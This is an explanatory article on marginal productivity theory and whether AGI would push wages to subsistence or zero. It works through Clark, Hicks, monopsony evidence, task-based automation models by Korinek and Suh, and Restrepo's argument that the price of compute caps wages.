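# Marginal productivity theory and whether AGI would drive wages to zero

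## Why a competitive wage equals the marginal product of labour

Marginal productivity theory, developed in the late nineteenth century, is the standard economic account of how a market economy divides income between workers and owners of capital. According to the theory, a worker's wage in a competitive market equals the value of the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more unit of labour when all other inputs are held fixed.

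The theory is now used in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to perform every task that humans can. Some economists and AI forecasters use it to argue that AGI would make wages collapse, because it would act like a vast increase in the supply of labour. Others use the same theory to conclude that wages would hold up. The dispute covers three questions: whether the wage falls, whether the labour share (the fraction of total income paid as wages) falls, and whether the wage still buys subsistence. The answers can differ even within one very simple economy.

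### From one employer to the whole market

Suppose a farmer sells wheat and hires labourers on too small a scale to affect the market price or wage. Another labourer is worth hiring as long as the extra wheat sells for more than the wage. With the same land and tools, each additional labourer adds less wheat than the one before, so the farmer stops hiring when the last labourer's extra wheat is worth exactly the wage. The farmer's profit is pF(K, L) − wL − rK, where F is the output from K units of capital and L units of labour, p is the price of output, w is the wage and r is the cost of using a unit of capital. Profit is highest where w = p × MPL, where MPL is the marginal product of labour. If we measure wages in units of output, this becomes w = MPL.

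This explains how many people one farmer hires at a given wage, but not what determines the wage. In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), the American economist John Bates Clark explained the wage by imagining an isolated island with a fixed population, all of whom must find work there. No outside market sets their pay. If an employer pays a worker less than the worker's presence adds to output, a rival can profit by offering slightly more, and the bidding stops only when pay reaches the marginal product. If workers hold out for more than that, employers do better without them. The wage on the island therefore adjusts to the number of workers.

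Workers of equal ability then all earn what the last worker adds, because they are interchangeable. This includes those who seem to have added more when fewer people worked the fields. Clark stressed that the "final" worker is no particular person, and certainly not the weakest, because whoever leaves, the others rearrange themselves and output falls by the same amount.

### What Clark and Hicks each added

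Clark's version of the test was to withdraw a cross-section of workers from every industry and measure the lost output. If a hundred typical workers leave and daily output falls by two hundred dollars, the natural wage is two dollars a day. The test isolates labour only if the amount of capital stays the same while its form changes to suit the smaller workforce, so that an abandoned pick and shovel become a better horse and cart. Clark then applied the same principle to capital, adding it to a fixed workforce to obtain the rate of interest.

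Clark also wanted the result to settle a moral question. Socialists charged that employers robbed workers of what they produced, and Clark replied that free competition gives labour what labour creates. Fiorito and Vatiero rightly treat this ethical claim as a separate strand of his work. Clark declined to say whether a rule of "to each his product" is just in the highest sense, which he called "a matter of pure ethics". He argued only that if people are entitled to what they create, competitive wages respect that entitlement.

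Even the conditional claim goes further than the wage rule. A worker's marginal product is the difference between total output with and without that worker, and its size depends on how many other workers and machines are present. In Clark's own example, a man fishing from a canoe cannot sort his catch into fish due to himself and fish due to the canoe. A worker's pay can also fall because more workers have arrived, even though he is doing the same work as before. The rule predicts what employers will pay but doesn't establish whether the worker deserves that amount.

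The British economist J. R. Hicks restated the rule more cautiously in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), denying that a wage must "always (or even normally)" equal the marginal product. The two are equal in full equilibrium, which real labour markets seldom reach. When wages are below the marginal product, employers have a reason to expand and to use more labour relative to other inputs. When wages are above it, they have a reason to cut back, though they may wait until their machinery needs replacing.

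Flatau, in *Hicks's The Theory of Wages* (2002), considers Hicks's emphasis on substitution between inputs the book's main contribution on the demand side. A firm looks for its cheapest method of production, and has found it when the last pound spent on labour adds as much output as the last pound spent on any other input.

### A worked example

Suppose output is Y = K^0.5 L^0.5, where K is capital and L is labour. The marginal product of labour is then 0.5 × (K/L)^0.5, and that of capital is 0.5 × (L/K)^0.5.

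| Capital and labour | Output | Wage | Total wages | Return per unit of capital | Total return to capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 100, L = 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.50 | 50 |
| K = 100, L = 200 | 141.4 | 0.35 | 70.7 | 0.71 | 70.7 |
| K = 200, L = 200 | 200 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |

In the first row, losing one worker would reduce output from 100 to about 99.5, so a worker is worth 0.50 to an employer. In the second row, doubling the number of workers cuts the wage by 29 per cent, to 0.35. Workers are as skilled and diligent as before, but each has half as much capital to work with. Total wages still rise, and the labour share remains one half. Doubling the capital as well restores the old ratio of capital to workers and the old wage. Clark likewise concluded that population growth by itself impoverishes workers and that growing capital makes them more productive.

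Wages and returns to capital add up to total output in every row because the example has constant returns to scale, meaning that raising both inputs by a given percentage raises output by the same percentage. If labour and capital each rise by 1 per cent, output rises by 1 per cent of L × MPL plus 1 per cent of K × MPK, where MPK is the marginal product of capital. With constant returns this must also be 1 per cent of Y, so Y = L × MPL + K × MPK. If both exponents were 0.6, paying each input its marginal product would take 120 per cent of output, which no employer could pay, and if both were 0.4, it would leave a fifth of output unclaimed.

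The economist Philip Wicksteed raised this adding-up problem in 1894 and solved it by assuming constant returns at every scale. Hicks, following Léon Walras and Knut Wicksell, showed that a weaker condition is enough. If competition drives each firm to the size at which its cost per unit is lowest, small changes in scale leave unit cost nearly unchanged, and the payments add up at that size. He conceded that a difficulty remained, since firms must eventually become less efficient as they grow, or the number and size of firms in an industry would be undetermined.

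### Substitution and the labour share

The labour share stayed at one half in the example because of the particular formula used. Hicks introduced the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input replaces another, to handle the general case. It is zero when a unit of output always needs the same quantity of an input, and infinite when the inputs are practically identical. It equals one when an increase in one input raises the marginal product of the other in the same proportion as it raises output, as in the table, where doubling labour raises both output and the return per unit of capital by 41 per cent. For two inputs under constant returns, his formula amounts to σ = (MPL × MPK) / (Y × C), where C is the amount by which one more unit of capital raises the marginal product of labour.

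Hicks derived a rule about income shares from this. An increase in the supply of an input raises its share of income if σ is above one and lowers it if σ is below one. The price of the more plentiful input falls in either case, and σ determines whether the fall outweighs the extra quantity. Since σ is the same whichever input grows, the rule also covers how labour's share changes when capital grows.

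The next table shows the effect of doubling capital while labour stays fixed, starting from 100 units of each, a wage of 0.50 and a labour share of one half. It uses the standard formula with a constant σ, Y = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

| σ | Wage after capital doubles | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 41% |
| Infinite | 0.50 | 33% |

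With σ at 2, workers earn more than before, but their share of income shrinks. Hicks thought labour's share would probably fall whenever real wages rose rapidly, because active invention keeps σ high. But in his figures for Britain, property's share of home-produced income fell from about 34 per cent in 1880 to 31 per cent in 1913, and he inferred that σ was slightly below one in those years.

Hicks also allowed that a strongly labour-saving invention could reduce the marginal product of labour itself, and with it the wage. He thought this was extremely unlikely to cause a general fall in real wages, and that any such fall would be temporary because higher profits would finance new capital, which would raise wages again. With an infinite σ, wages would not recover this way, because extra capital does not change the wage in the bottom row.

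### Employers with market power

The derivation assumed that an employer who pays slightly less than the going wage loses every worker. Real employers usually lose only some. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026), a survey of research on employers' power over wages, defines that power by the elasticity of labour supply to a single firm, η. If η is 2, a firm that cuts its wage by 10 per cent loses about 20 per cent of its workforce. Under perfect competition, η is infinite.

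When η, the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, is finite, the firm must raise the wage to hire one more worker. If it pays everyone the same rate, it must also raise the wage of its existing workers, so the extra worker costs w × (1 + 1/η). The firm hires until this cost equals the worker's marginal revenue product, the extra revenue the worker brings in. The wage is therefore η/(1 + η) times the marginal revenue product, or two thirds of it when η = 2.

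The best-known estimate for the United States is close to that. *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein, 2022) used administrative records from 1976 to 2014 to estimate production functions for manufacturing plants and calculate what an additional worker was worth to each plant. On average this was 1.53 times the wage, so workers were paid about 65 per cent of their marginal value to the plant. Caldwell and colleagues collected 73 studies of many countries and occupations and found a median η of 1.9, which implies almost the same fraction. More recent work by Kroft and colleagues (2025), which the survey describes, suggests that employers have less power over wages. It used the outcomes of government procurement auctions for construction projects as shocks to individual firms and found an η of about 4, which implies a wage of roughly 80 per cent of the marginal revenue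 product.

None of these fractions is precise. Caldwell and colleagues warn against converting η into pay mechanically, because minimum wages, bargaining and the need to motivate staff also affect what firms pay. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (2026) explains that any error in specifying the production function carries over into the estimate of market power. Estimates for US manufacturing show how much this can matter. Yeh and colleagues found that the gap between pay and marginal product narrowed from the late 1970s to the early 2000s and then widened sharply, whereas Kirov and Traina (2023), in *Labor Market Power and Technological Change in US Manufacturing*, found that the ratio of marginal product to pay rose from 1 in 1972 to 2 in 2014. The level of employer power in the sector is therefore better established than its trend.

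Hicks called exploitation by a monopolist employer "improbable", but the evidence has gone against him. Even by Clark's own standard, many employers keep part of what their workers produce. The wage is still linked to the marginal product, though more loosely. If η stays the same, halving the marginal revenue product halves the wage. But η can change, so wages can fall even when productivity doesn't. It also differs between groups of workers. *Do Temporary Workers Face Higher Wage Markdowns* (2025) finds that employers in Indian car plants keep about 40 per cent of the marginal revenue product of temporary workers, but only about 10 per cent for permanent workers, whose unions bargain for them.

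### Whether capital is a single quantity

Economists at Cambridge in England raised a different objection, which they debated with economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from the mid-1950s to the mid-1970s. *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies* (Cohen and Harcourt, 2003) traces the dispute to Joan Robinson's complaint that students learn to write output as a function of labour and capital without asking what units capital is measured in. Looms and lorries have no common physical unit, so adding them up requires their values. But the value of a machine depends on the rate of interest, which the quantity of capital was supposed to help determine.

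In 1966 Paul Samuelson, on the American side of the debate, used an example to show that a falling interest rate does not steadily move firms towards methods that use more capital. One method of making champagne takes 7 units of labour two years before the sale. Another takes 2 units three years before and 6 units one year before. With no interest, the first method is cheaper because it uses 7 units rather than 8. At interest rates between 50 and 100 per cent, the second is cheaper. Above 100 per cent, the first is cheaper again because the second incurs so much compound interest on its earliest labour. The first method is therefore cheaper at both low and high interest rates.

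Samuelson conceded that the simple inverse relation between the quantity of capital and its return does not always hold. His colleague Robert Solow continued to defend one-good models, arguing on empirical grounds that they capture the main features of growth. Cohen and Harcourt conclude that in later general equilibrium theory, which lists every input separately, each input still earns its own marginal product, but a more plentiful input need not be cheaper.

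The hiring rule therefore stands, because an employer can decide whether to hire another worker without knowing the nation's total capital. Clark's idea of a pick and shovel turning into a better horse and cart is harder to defend, and so is any general law that more capital means higher wages. The tables above avoid the problem only because they treat capital as one uniform substance. Their results hold for economies close enough to that description, and how close a real economy comes is an empirical question.

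### No guarantee of subsistence

The derivation does not link the marginal product of labour to the cost of staying alive. Classical economists from David Ricardo onwards made that link through population. In Paul Douglas's summary, in *Economic Essays in Honor of John Bates Clark* (1927), wages above subsistence led to more births and fewer deaths, and the larger workforce then brought wages back down. Clark took the supplies of labour and capital as given, which Douglas considered perhaps the most serious gap in the marginal theory. Clark's theory therefore had no mechanism that would stop a fall in wages at any particular level.

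Clark assumed, but did not derive, that surplus workers could find employment "at some living rate". Elsewhere in the same chapter he observed that if Belgium's surplus population had to live off the country's barren sands, its earnings would fall below the starvation limit. Wages can also fall below subsistence in the worked example. Suppose a worker needs 0.40 units of output to live. With 100 workers and 100 units of capital, the wage is 0.50, which is enough. With 200 workers and the same capital, the wage is 0.35, even though everyone has a job, every employer pays the full marginal product, and labour still receives half of all income. Output per worker is 0.71, so the economy produces enough to keep all of them alive, but those who own no capital cannot live on their wages.

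## How automation first raises and then lowers the marginal product of labour

The production functions so far treated labour and capital as two undivided inputs, so they cannot show how wages change as machines take over one kind of work after another. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) instead divides production into tasks and follows the wage as machines become able to do more of them. In this model, AGI means full automation, when machines can do every task.

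### Tasks ranked by difficulty

Korinek and Suh divide work into tasks much smaller than the duties in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, interpreting students' questions and reading their facial expressions. They rank these tasks by complexity, preferably measured by the compute (computing resources) a machine needs for each. The ranking can differ sharply from what people find hard. Arithmetic takes a machine almost no compute, while walking over uneven ground takes a great deal. In their model, machines can do every task below some level of complexity and none above it at any moment. That level rises exponentially, as computing power has, and the automated fraction of tasks, Φ, rises with it.

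The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so doing more of one task makes up poorly for doing less of another, and the scarcest tasks limit output. Capital and labour are perfect substitutes within any task that machines can do, and Korinek and Suh choose units so that one unit of either does the same amount of work. Ten units of capital per unit of labour is therefore enough machinery to do ten times the work of the entire workforce on tasks that machines can do.

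### The productivity and displacement effects

While workers are scarce relative to machines, they do only the tasks that machines cannot. The wage still equals the marginal product of labour, which is now

w = A^((σ − 1)/σ) × (Y/L)^(1/σ) × (1 − Φ)^(1/σ)

where A is the general level of productivity. Automation raises output per worker, Y/L, because plentiful capital takes over work that scarce labour used to do. This productivity effect pushes the wage up. Automation also shrinks 1 − Φ, the share of tasks left to humans. The same workers then crowd into fewer tasks, and an extra worker adds less. This displacement effect pushes the wage down.

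For example, if K = 10, L = 1, σ = 0.5 and A = 1, output is Y = 1/(Φ²/10 + (1 − Φ)²) and the wage is [Y(1 − Φ)]².

| Automated fraction | Output | Wage | Return per unit of capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 30% | 2.0 | 1.97 | 0.00 | 98% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.31 | 0.03 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.66 | 0.25 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.70 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.21 | 0.98 | 11% |
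| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9% |

Going from 50 to 60 per cent automation raises output by 40 per cent and cuts the share of tasks done by humans by a fifth. Output multiplied by the human share rises by 12 per cent, and the wage, which is the square of that product, rises by 26 per cent. Going from 80 to 90 per cent automation raises output by only 14 per cent but halves the human share, so the wage falls by two thirds. The wage peaks at about 70 per cent automation.

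The wage and its purchasing power are the same in the first and last rows, but output grows elevenfold between them, and the owners of capital receive the whole gain.

### Why labour's premium ends before full automation

Each automated task receives K/Φ units of capital, and each human task receives L/(1 − Φ) units of labour. A unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital only while each human task receives fewer units than each automated task. The amounts are equal when Φ = K/(K + L). In the example, this happens when Φ is 10/11, or about 91 per cent, and every task receives 11 units.

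Beyond that point, crowding all workers into the few remaining human tasks would waste labour, so firms move some of them to tasks that machines can also do. A worker on those tasks has the same marginal product as a machine, and both earn 1. The wage has already collapsed, even though machines still cannot do 9 per cent of tasks. Further automation changes neither output nor the wage.

Stronger complementarity between tasks (a lower σ) makes the wage peak higher and the fall steeper, but it does not change the threshold at which the fall ends. In Korinek and Suh's example with ten units of capital and a σ of 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent before the automated fraction reaches 91 per cent.

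### The race with capital accumulation

More capital raises the threshold. With 100 units instead of ten, labour would keep its premium until machines could do 99 per cent of tasks. Automation also encourages investment by raising the return on capital. The wage therefore depends on whether saving adds capital faster than automation spreads it over more tasks.

Suppose machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks every year, without ever finishing. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, the fastest rate at which capital can keep growing is (A − ρ − δ)/η, or 18 per cent a year. A = 0.5 is the yearly output of a unit of capital once machines do nearly everything, ρ = 0.04 is the yearly rate at which households discount the future, δ = 0.10 is the yearly depreciation rate of capital, and η = 2 measures how reluctant households are to postpone consumption. The wage grows forever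 if human tasks disappear more slowly than 18 per cent a year, but collapses to 0.50 if they disappear faster. The next table applies their formulas, with saving fixed at its long-run rate.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year | Long-run labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 29% |
| 9% | 18% | 0% |
| 14% | 8% | 0% |
| 20% | None; the wage collapses | 0% |

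At automation rates up to 9 per cent, faster automation speeds up wage growth because it puts abundant capital to use. Above 9 per cent, capital is the bottleneck, and faster automation slows wage growth. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages grow without limit while labour's share of income approaches zero. Korinek and Suh's proposition gives a limit of one for the labour share in this range, but this appears to be a mistake, because their production function implies zero, as does their formula for slower automation when the rate reaches 9 per cent.

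The 18 per cent threshold depends heavily on A. When A is 0.5, a machine earns back half its cost every year, which leads households to save 56 per cent of output in the long run. If A were 0.3, the threshold would be 8 per cent.

### Four scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. All start with machines able to do 61 per cent of tasks, 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour and a labour share of 66 per cent, which together imply a wage of about 1.40. In the "business-as-usual" scenario, machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year, and wages grow almost as fast.

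Two AGI scenarios use timelines from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI might be five to 20 years away. In the 20-year scenario, wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year scenario, they collapse after about three years. In both, wages end about 64 per cent below their starting level, while output goes on to grow by 18 per cent a year.

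In the last scenario, AI automates a large share of tasks quickly, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse much as they do in the five-year version. But capital keeps accumulating, and around the ninth year labour becomes scarce again and wages start to rise. A collapse before full automation can therefore be temporary. In extensions of the model, a fixed factor such as minerals worsens the outlook for wages, and automated research improves it.

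The wage stops falling at 0.50 because a displaced worker can still do a machine's job for what the machine would cost. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) leaves out this fallback, because human labour in its production function contributes only to tasks that machines have not taken over. With a constant supply of labour, the wage therefore tends to zero as those tasks vanish, unless other inputs, or the productivity gains AI brings to the remaining human work, grow fast enough to compensate.

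Income per surviving job can hold steady or rise even as total labour income disappears. In Edhan and Hellman's model, a job survives as long as at least one of its core tasks needs a human. If every job has five core tasks, drawn at random, and machines can do 90 per cent of all tasks, 41 per cent of jobs survive. If machines can do 99 per cent, about 5 per cent of jobs survive. Beyond that point, jobs disappear about as fast as the tasks that need a human, so the loss of labour income can come entirely from lost jobs.

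Edhan and Hellman also change the race by asking whose savings pay for the machines. Korinek and Suh assume a single household that receives all income and saves part of it. If workers' savings partly fund automation, then automation that cuts labour income also cuts its own funding. This no longer limits automation once the owners of capital and AI systems save enough from their own income to pay for more of it, a point Edhan and Hellman call breakaway. An economy can reach breakaway while many tasks still need humans.

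### Would enough human tasks remain?

Complementarity is the most direct reason to doubt that wages would collapse. If output requires every task and machines can do 99 per cent of them, the last 1 per cent becomes a bottleneck and the people who can do it become very valuable. Korinek and Suh's formulas support this argument if capital keeps pace with automation. If capital adjusted instantly to each advance, the wage in their calibration would exceed 1,100 at 99 per cent automation, then drop to 0.50 at 100 per cent. But a wage above 1,100 would require about 8,900 units of capital per unit of labour, compared with 4.6 at the start.

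*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) contains a similar result for a different model. Automation raises the wage while lowering the labour share when AI capital and labour are complements, but it lowers the wage when they are perfect substitutes.

The argument depends on a thick tail of tasks that only humans can do. One version of Korinek and Suh's abstract refers to this thick tail, while the version published by the National Bureau of Economic Research refers to sufficiently slow automation. These amount to the same condition, because the yearly loss of human tasks depends on both how thin the tail is and how quickly machines advance along it. It is doubtful that the tail goes on for ever, because the brain's finite computing power suggests an upper limit on the complexity of anything humans do.

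Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, conclude that complementarity can hold back wages in the long run. In their model, AI becomes more productive at a task as data from past performance of that task accumulates. When tasks are complements, the economy must keep performing the ones AI does badly, and this work generates the data that AI lacks, so labour, in their phrase, "trains its own replacement". Wages rise at first and then level off, because the productivity and displacement effects eventually cancel out.

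Wages grow without limit in this model only if tasks are such close substitutes that production concentrates in those where data is already plentiful, while humans do the rest. With the returns to data used in the simulations, this requires an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) above 5. Even then, wages do not grow without limit if data from each task helps AI, directly or indirectly, with every other task.

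The process could still take a very long time. With those same returns to data and a fixed stock of capital, each halving of the share of tasks left to humans eventually takes about 15 times as long as all the time before it. Farboodi and colleagues also count a task as automated only when a machine does it more cheaply than a person, whereas Korinek and Suh's Φ covers everything machines can do.

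New tasks might also keep labour scarce. Economists including Daron Acemoglu, Pascual Restrepo and David Autor have observed that innovation typically creates new kinds of work. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs only recombine old elementary tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of defining a goal, writing a draft, reading the result and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did before generative AI existed.

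This answer is convincing for full automation, since a machine that can do every elementary task can also do any combination of them. It is less convincing for partial automation. Korinek and Suh hold the mix of elementary tasks fixed, but new jobs could draw heavily on the tasks that machines cannot yet do, which would raise the demand for labour. Farboodi and colleagues expect this increase to be temporary. People need less data than AI to learn something new, so they have an advantage only until enough data accumulates. The benefit to workers depends on whether new tasks appear faster than AI can apply what it has learned from similar ones.

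### Which side of the peak today's economies are on

If wages rise and then fall with automation, the effect of further automation on wages depends on whether the economy has passed the peak. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that further automation would still raise the average wage while reducing labour's share. The wage equals the labour share times output per worker, so the wage can rise as the share falls if output per worker rises enough. They prove that, under competition and constant returns to scale, the labour share that maximises the wage depends only on capital per worker. In the example with ten units of capital, this share is 65 per cent.

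They fitted a production function with a constant σ to American data for 1954–2019 and to pooled data for 11 other industrialised countries, mostly for 1995–2021, and estimate that the labour share is above the wage-maximising level in all 12. In the United States, they estimate that a 1 per cent fall in the labour share would raise the wage by about 2.4 per cent. They attribute about 16 per cent of American real wage growth over the period to the falling labour share, and most of the rest to higher productivity and more capital per worker. In the other countries the labour share rose slightly, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6 per cent.

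Autor and Kausik assume competitive markets in which technology or investment changes the labour share. If employers' market power reduces it instead, they expect wages to fall too.

Their estimate also depends on the units used to measure capital. When σ is close to one, as in their American estimate of 0.92, a 1 per cent fall in the labour share changes the wage by roughly λ × ln(k) − 1 per cent, where λ is the labour share and k is capital per hour worked. If λ is 0.6 and k is 250 dollars, the wage rises by 2.3 per cent. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, k is 0.25, its logarithm is negative and the wage falls by 1.8 per cent. The sign changes because the calculation holds the productivity term A constant while the labour share changes, and what it means to hold A constant depends on the units. The theorem is unaffected, but the estimates are weak evidence that further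 automation would still raise wages in all 12 countries.

In Korinek and Suh's calibration, by contrast, more automation without more capital would lower the wage from the outset. With capital fixed at its starting level of 4.6 units, the wage peaks when machines can do 58 per cent of tasks, and the simulations begin at 61 per cent. However, Korinek and Suh chose this starting point to match the labour share, not by directly measuring what machines can do.

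### How far automation has come

The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) in a paper of the same name, measures how much remote work AI agents can automate and gives a rough sign of progress. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), describes the test, which consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

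The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects acceptably in October 2025 and 16.1 per cent by July 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed a score of 41.3 per cent for that model in its results table. 新智元 notes that some of the improvement up to July came from the set-up around the model. A second agent checked the work and sent it back for correction, and the leading model had a budget of up to 150 dollars per project, while its rivals had 50.

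The index does not measure Φ, because it scores whole projects and one failed step can make a whole project fail. If every project had ten independent steps, a 41.3 per cent success rate would mean that the agent could do about 92 per cent of the steps. Freelance projects also do not represent office work in general. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

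The index also leaves out physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings, and that they are cost-competitive for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. Each year over the past 50 years, robots have become able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work they previously could not. That is far below the 18 per cent a year at which wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's calibration, but it is a historical rate for physical work alone.

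## How far wages fall when machines can do every task

Machines that can do every task will not necessarily do all of them, because the compute they run on is limited and has other uses. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) uses this point to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI outperformed them at everything. His argument relies on comparative advantage. The producer who gives up least by doing a job has a comparative advantage in it, even if someone else does it better.

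### Comparative advantage and the price of compute

In Smith's example, one unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. AI is the better doctor, but using the compute for medicine has an opportunity cost of $2,000 an hour, the value of its best alternative use. The compute therefore goes to engineering, and the human sees the patient.

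The doctor has work, but the pay depends on what compute is worth. The doctor does a fifth as much as a unit of compute, so replacing the doctor takes a fifth of a unit. At $2,000 a unit, that costs $400, more than the $200 the doctor produces, so competition from AI does not hold the wage down. If the best alternative use of compute were worth only $500 a unit, replacing the doctor would cost $100, and no employer would pay the doctor more than that. Compute would also move into medicine until the price of an appointment halved, so an hour of the doctor's work would be worth only $100.

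Smith denies that abundant compute would have this effect, arguing that more AI makes society richer and a richer society demands more from AI, so AI's opportunity cost rises "without limit". When reposting the essay in 2026, Smith stressed that high wages were possible but not certain. They depend on constraints that limit AI but not people, such as a shortage of compute or legal limits on the energy and land that data centres use.

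### Why more compute does not keep raising the wage

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines what happens to wages as compute grows without limit. In its model, AGI means that some finite amount of compute can do any kind of work, including physical work through machines, whether or not that is a worthwhile use of the compute.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck when output can keep growing only if that work expands or becomes infinitely valuable. Energy production is a likely example. Other work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, is supplementary because the economy can grow without more of it.

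Suppose medicine and engineering are both bottlenecks and, as in Smith's example, AI does only engineering. As compute grows, engineering becomes more plentiful while the amount of medicine stays the same. Extra engineering loses value relative to extra medicine until it becomes worthwhile to use AI for both. This is consistent with the theory of comparative advantage, which does not require both sides to specialise. A large enough country produces both goods, and its costs then determine their relative price.

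Once AI does some of every kind of bottleneck work, and if there is no other kind, output is

Y = A(Q + CH)

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the number of workers, C is the compute needed to replace one worker and A is the output from one unit of compute. People do the work in which replacing them takes the most compute. The marginal product of labour, and so the wage, is A × C, which does not depend on Q.

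If A and C are both 1 and there are 100 workers, 100 units of compute give an output of 200, a wage of 1 and a labour share of 50 per cent. With 9,900 units, output is 10,000 and the labour share is 1 per cent, but the wage is still 1.

Smith is therefore right that compute keeps an opportunity cost, but wrong that this cost rises forever as compute becomes more abundant. The total value of compute grows without limit, but the value of one more unit falls towards A as compute accumulates. People in supplementary work may keep their jobs, but they earn less than A × C, because at any higher wage automating their work would be cheaper.

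The labour share could take a long time to approach zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^21 operations per second for the world's computers and 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. If replacing one person took 10^16, replacing eight billion would take 80,000 times the world's current compute. The labour share would approach zero sooner if AI needed less compute than a brain.

### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also proves that, under these assumptions, total wages cannot fall below their level in an economy without AI. Suppose that 1 per cent of workers, with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, leave to set up a "no-AGI zone" where they produce as people did before AI. With constant returns to scale, they produce 1 per cent of what the old economy produced. The rest of the economy loses their marginal product, which equals their wages. Since a competitive economy in this model already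 maximises output, their departure cannot raise the combined output of the zone and the rest of the economy. Their wages outside the zone must therefore be at least what they could produce inside it.

The guarantee covers total wages, so workers with some skills can still lose. Its baseline is also an economy in which people do all the work. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that today's economy is already partly automated, and that moving from partial to full automation might leave workers worse off.

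In Korinek and Suh's model, both claims can be true. In their calibration, the wage is 0.50 with either no automation or full automation but higher in between, and their simulations start at about 1.40.

A zone that recreated today's economy would also need today's machines. At the start of those simulations, a worker with 4.6 units of capital produces about 2.14 a year. Under full automation, each unit of capital can earn 0.50 a year elsewhere, so renting 4.6 units would cost 2.30, more than the worker produces. By renting less capital, the worker could keep 0.50 after rent, the same as the wage outside. But a worker who owned 4.6 units could earn 2.80 in total by renting them out and working for a wage. Full automation would therefore raise this person's income even though it would cut their wage by almost two thirds.

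Whether wages fall on the way to full automation depends partly on whether automation is limited by compute or by what AI can do. If AI can do tasks long before there is enough compute to do them cheaply, Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout the transition. If compute is plentiful and firms adopt each new capability at once, workers suddenly lose the extra pay they earned for a scarce skill once AI can do the last task that required it. Korinek and Suh's wage collapse is closer to the second case.

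The proof fails if production needs scarce inputs other than compute and labour, because the zone would have to compete with AI for them. Thompson and colleagues mention rare earth minerals. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss the same weakness, and Benzell suggests that AI might use up the wood before the people in the zone could get to it. Restrepo concedes the point but replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, the total of wages and income from those other inputs would still rise, though that would be little help to a worker who owns no land.

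Thompson and colleagues also question whether pay would still follow marginal products if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

### What lowers the cap

The cap on the wage is the price of compute multiplied by the amount needed to replace a worker. Whether more efficient AI lowers the cap depends on where AI improves.

Suppose output is the square root of the product of medicine and engineering, and a person can produce one unit of either in a day. There is enough compute for AI to do some of both, while people do whichever job saves more compute.

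| Compute to match a person in medicine | Compute to match a person in engineering | Value of a unit of compute | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Between the first two rows, AI becomes twice as efficient at both jobs. Replacing a doctor takes half as much compute, but each unit of compute is worth twice as much, so the wage stays the same. In the last row, AI has caught up in medicine, where people had their comparative advantage, and the wage is 0.50, half what it was in the first row. People would earn the same amount without AI if they divided their time between the two jobs. Korinek and Suh also find that the wage equals what people would earn without AI, because machines in their model match people equally well at every task they can do.

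AI is quickly becoming cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, reports that OpenAI's o3 model cost about $0.30 a question to score 75 per cent on a test of advanced science questions in January 2025. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna achieved roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question.

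If the cost of replacing Smith's doctor fell that fast, a cap of $400 would drop to about $31 after one year and $2.40 after two. But what that money buys depends on whether other prices fall too. If AI made everything the doctor buys cheaper at the same rate, the doctor would be no poorer.

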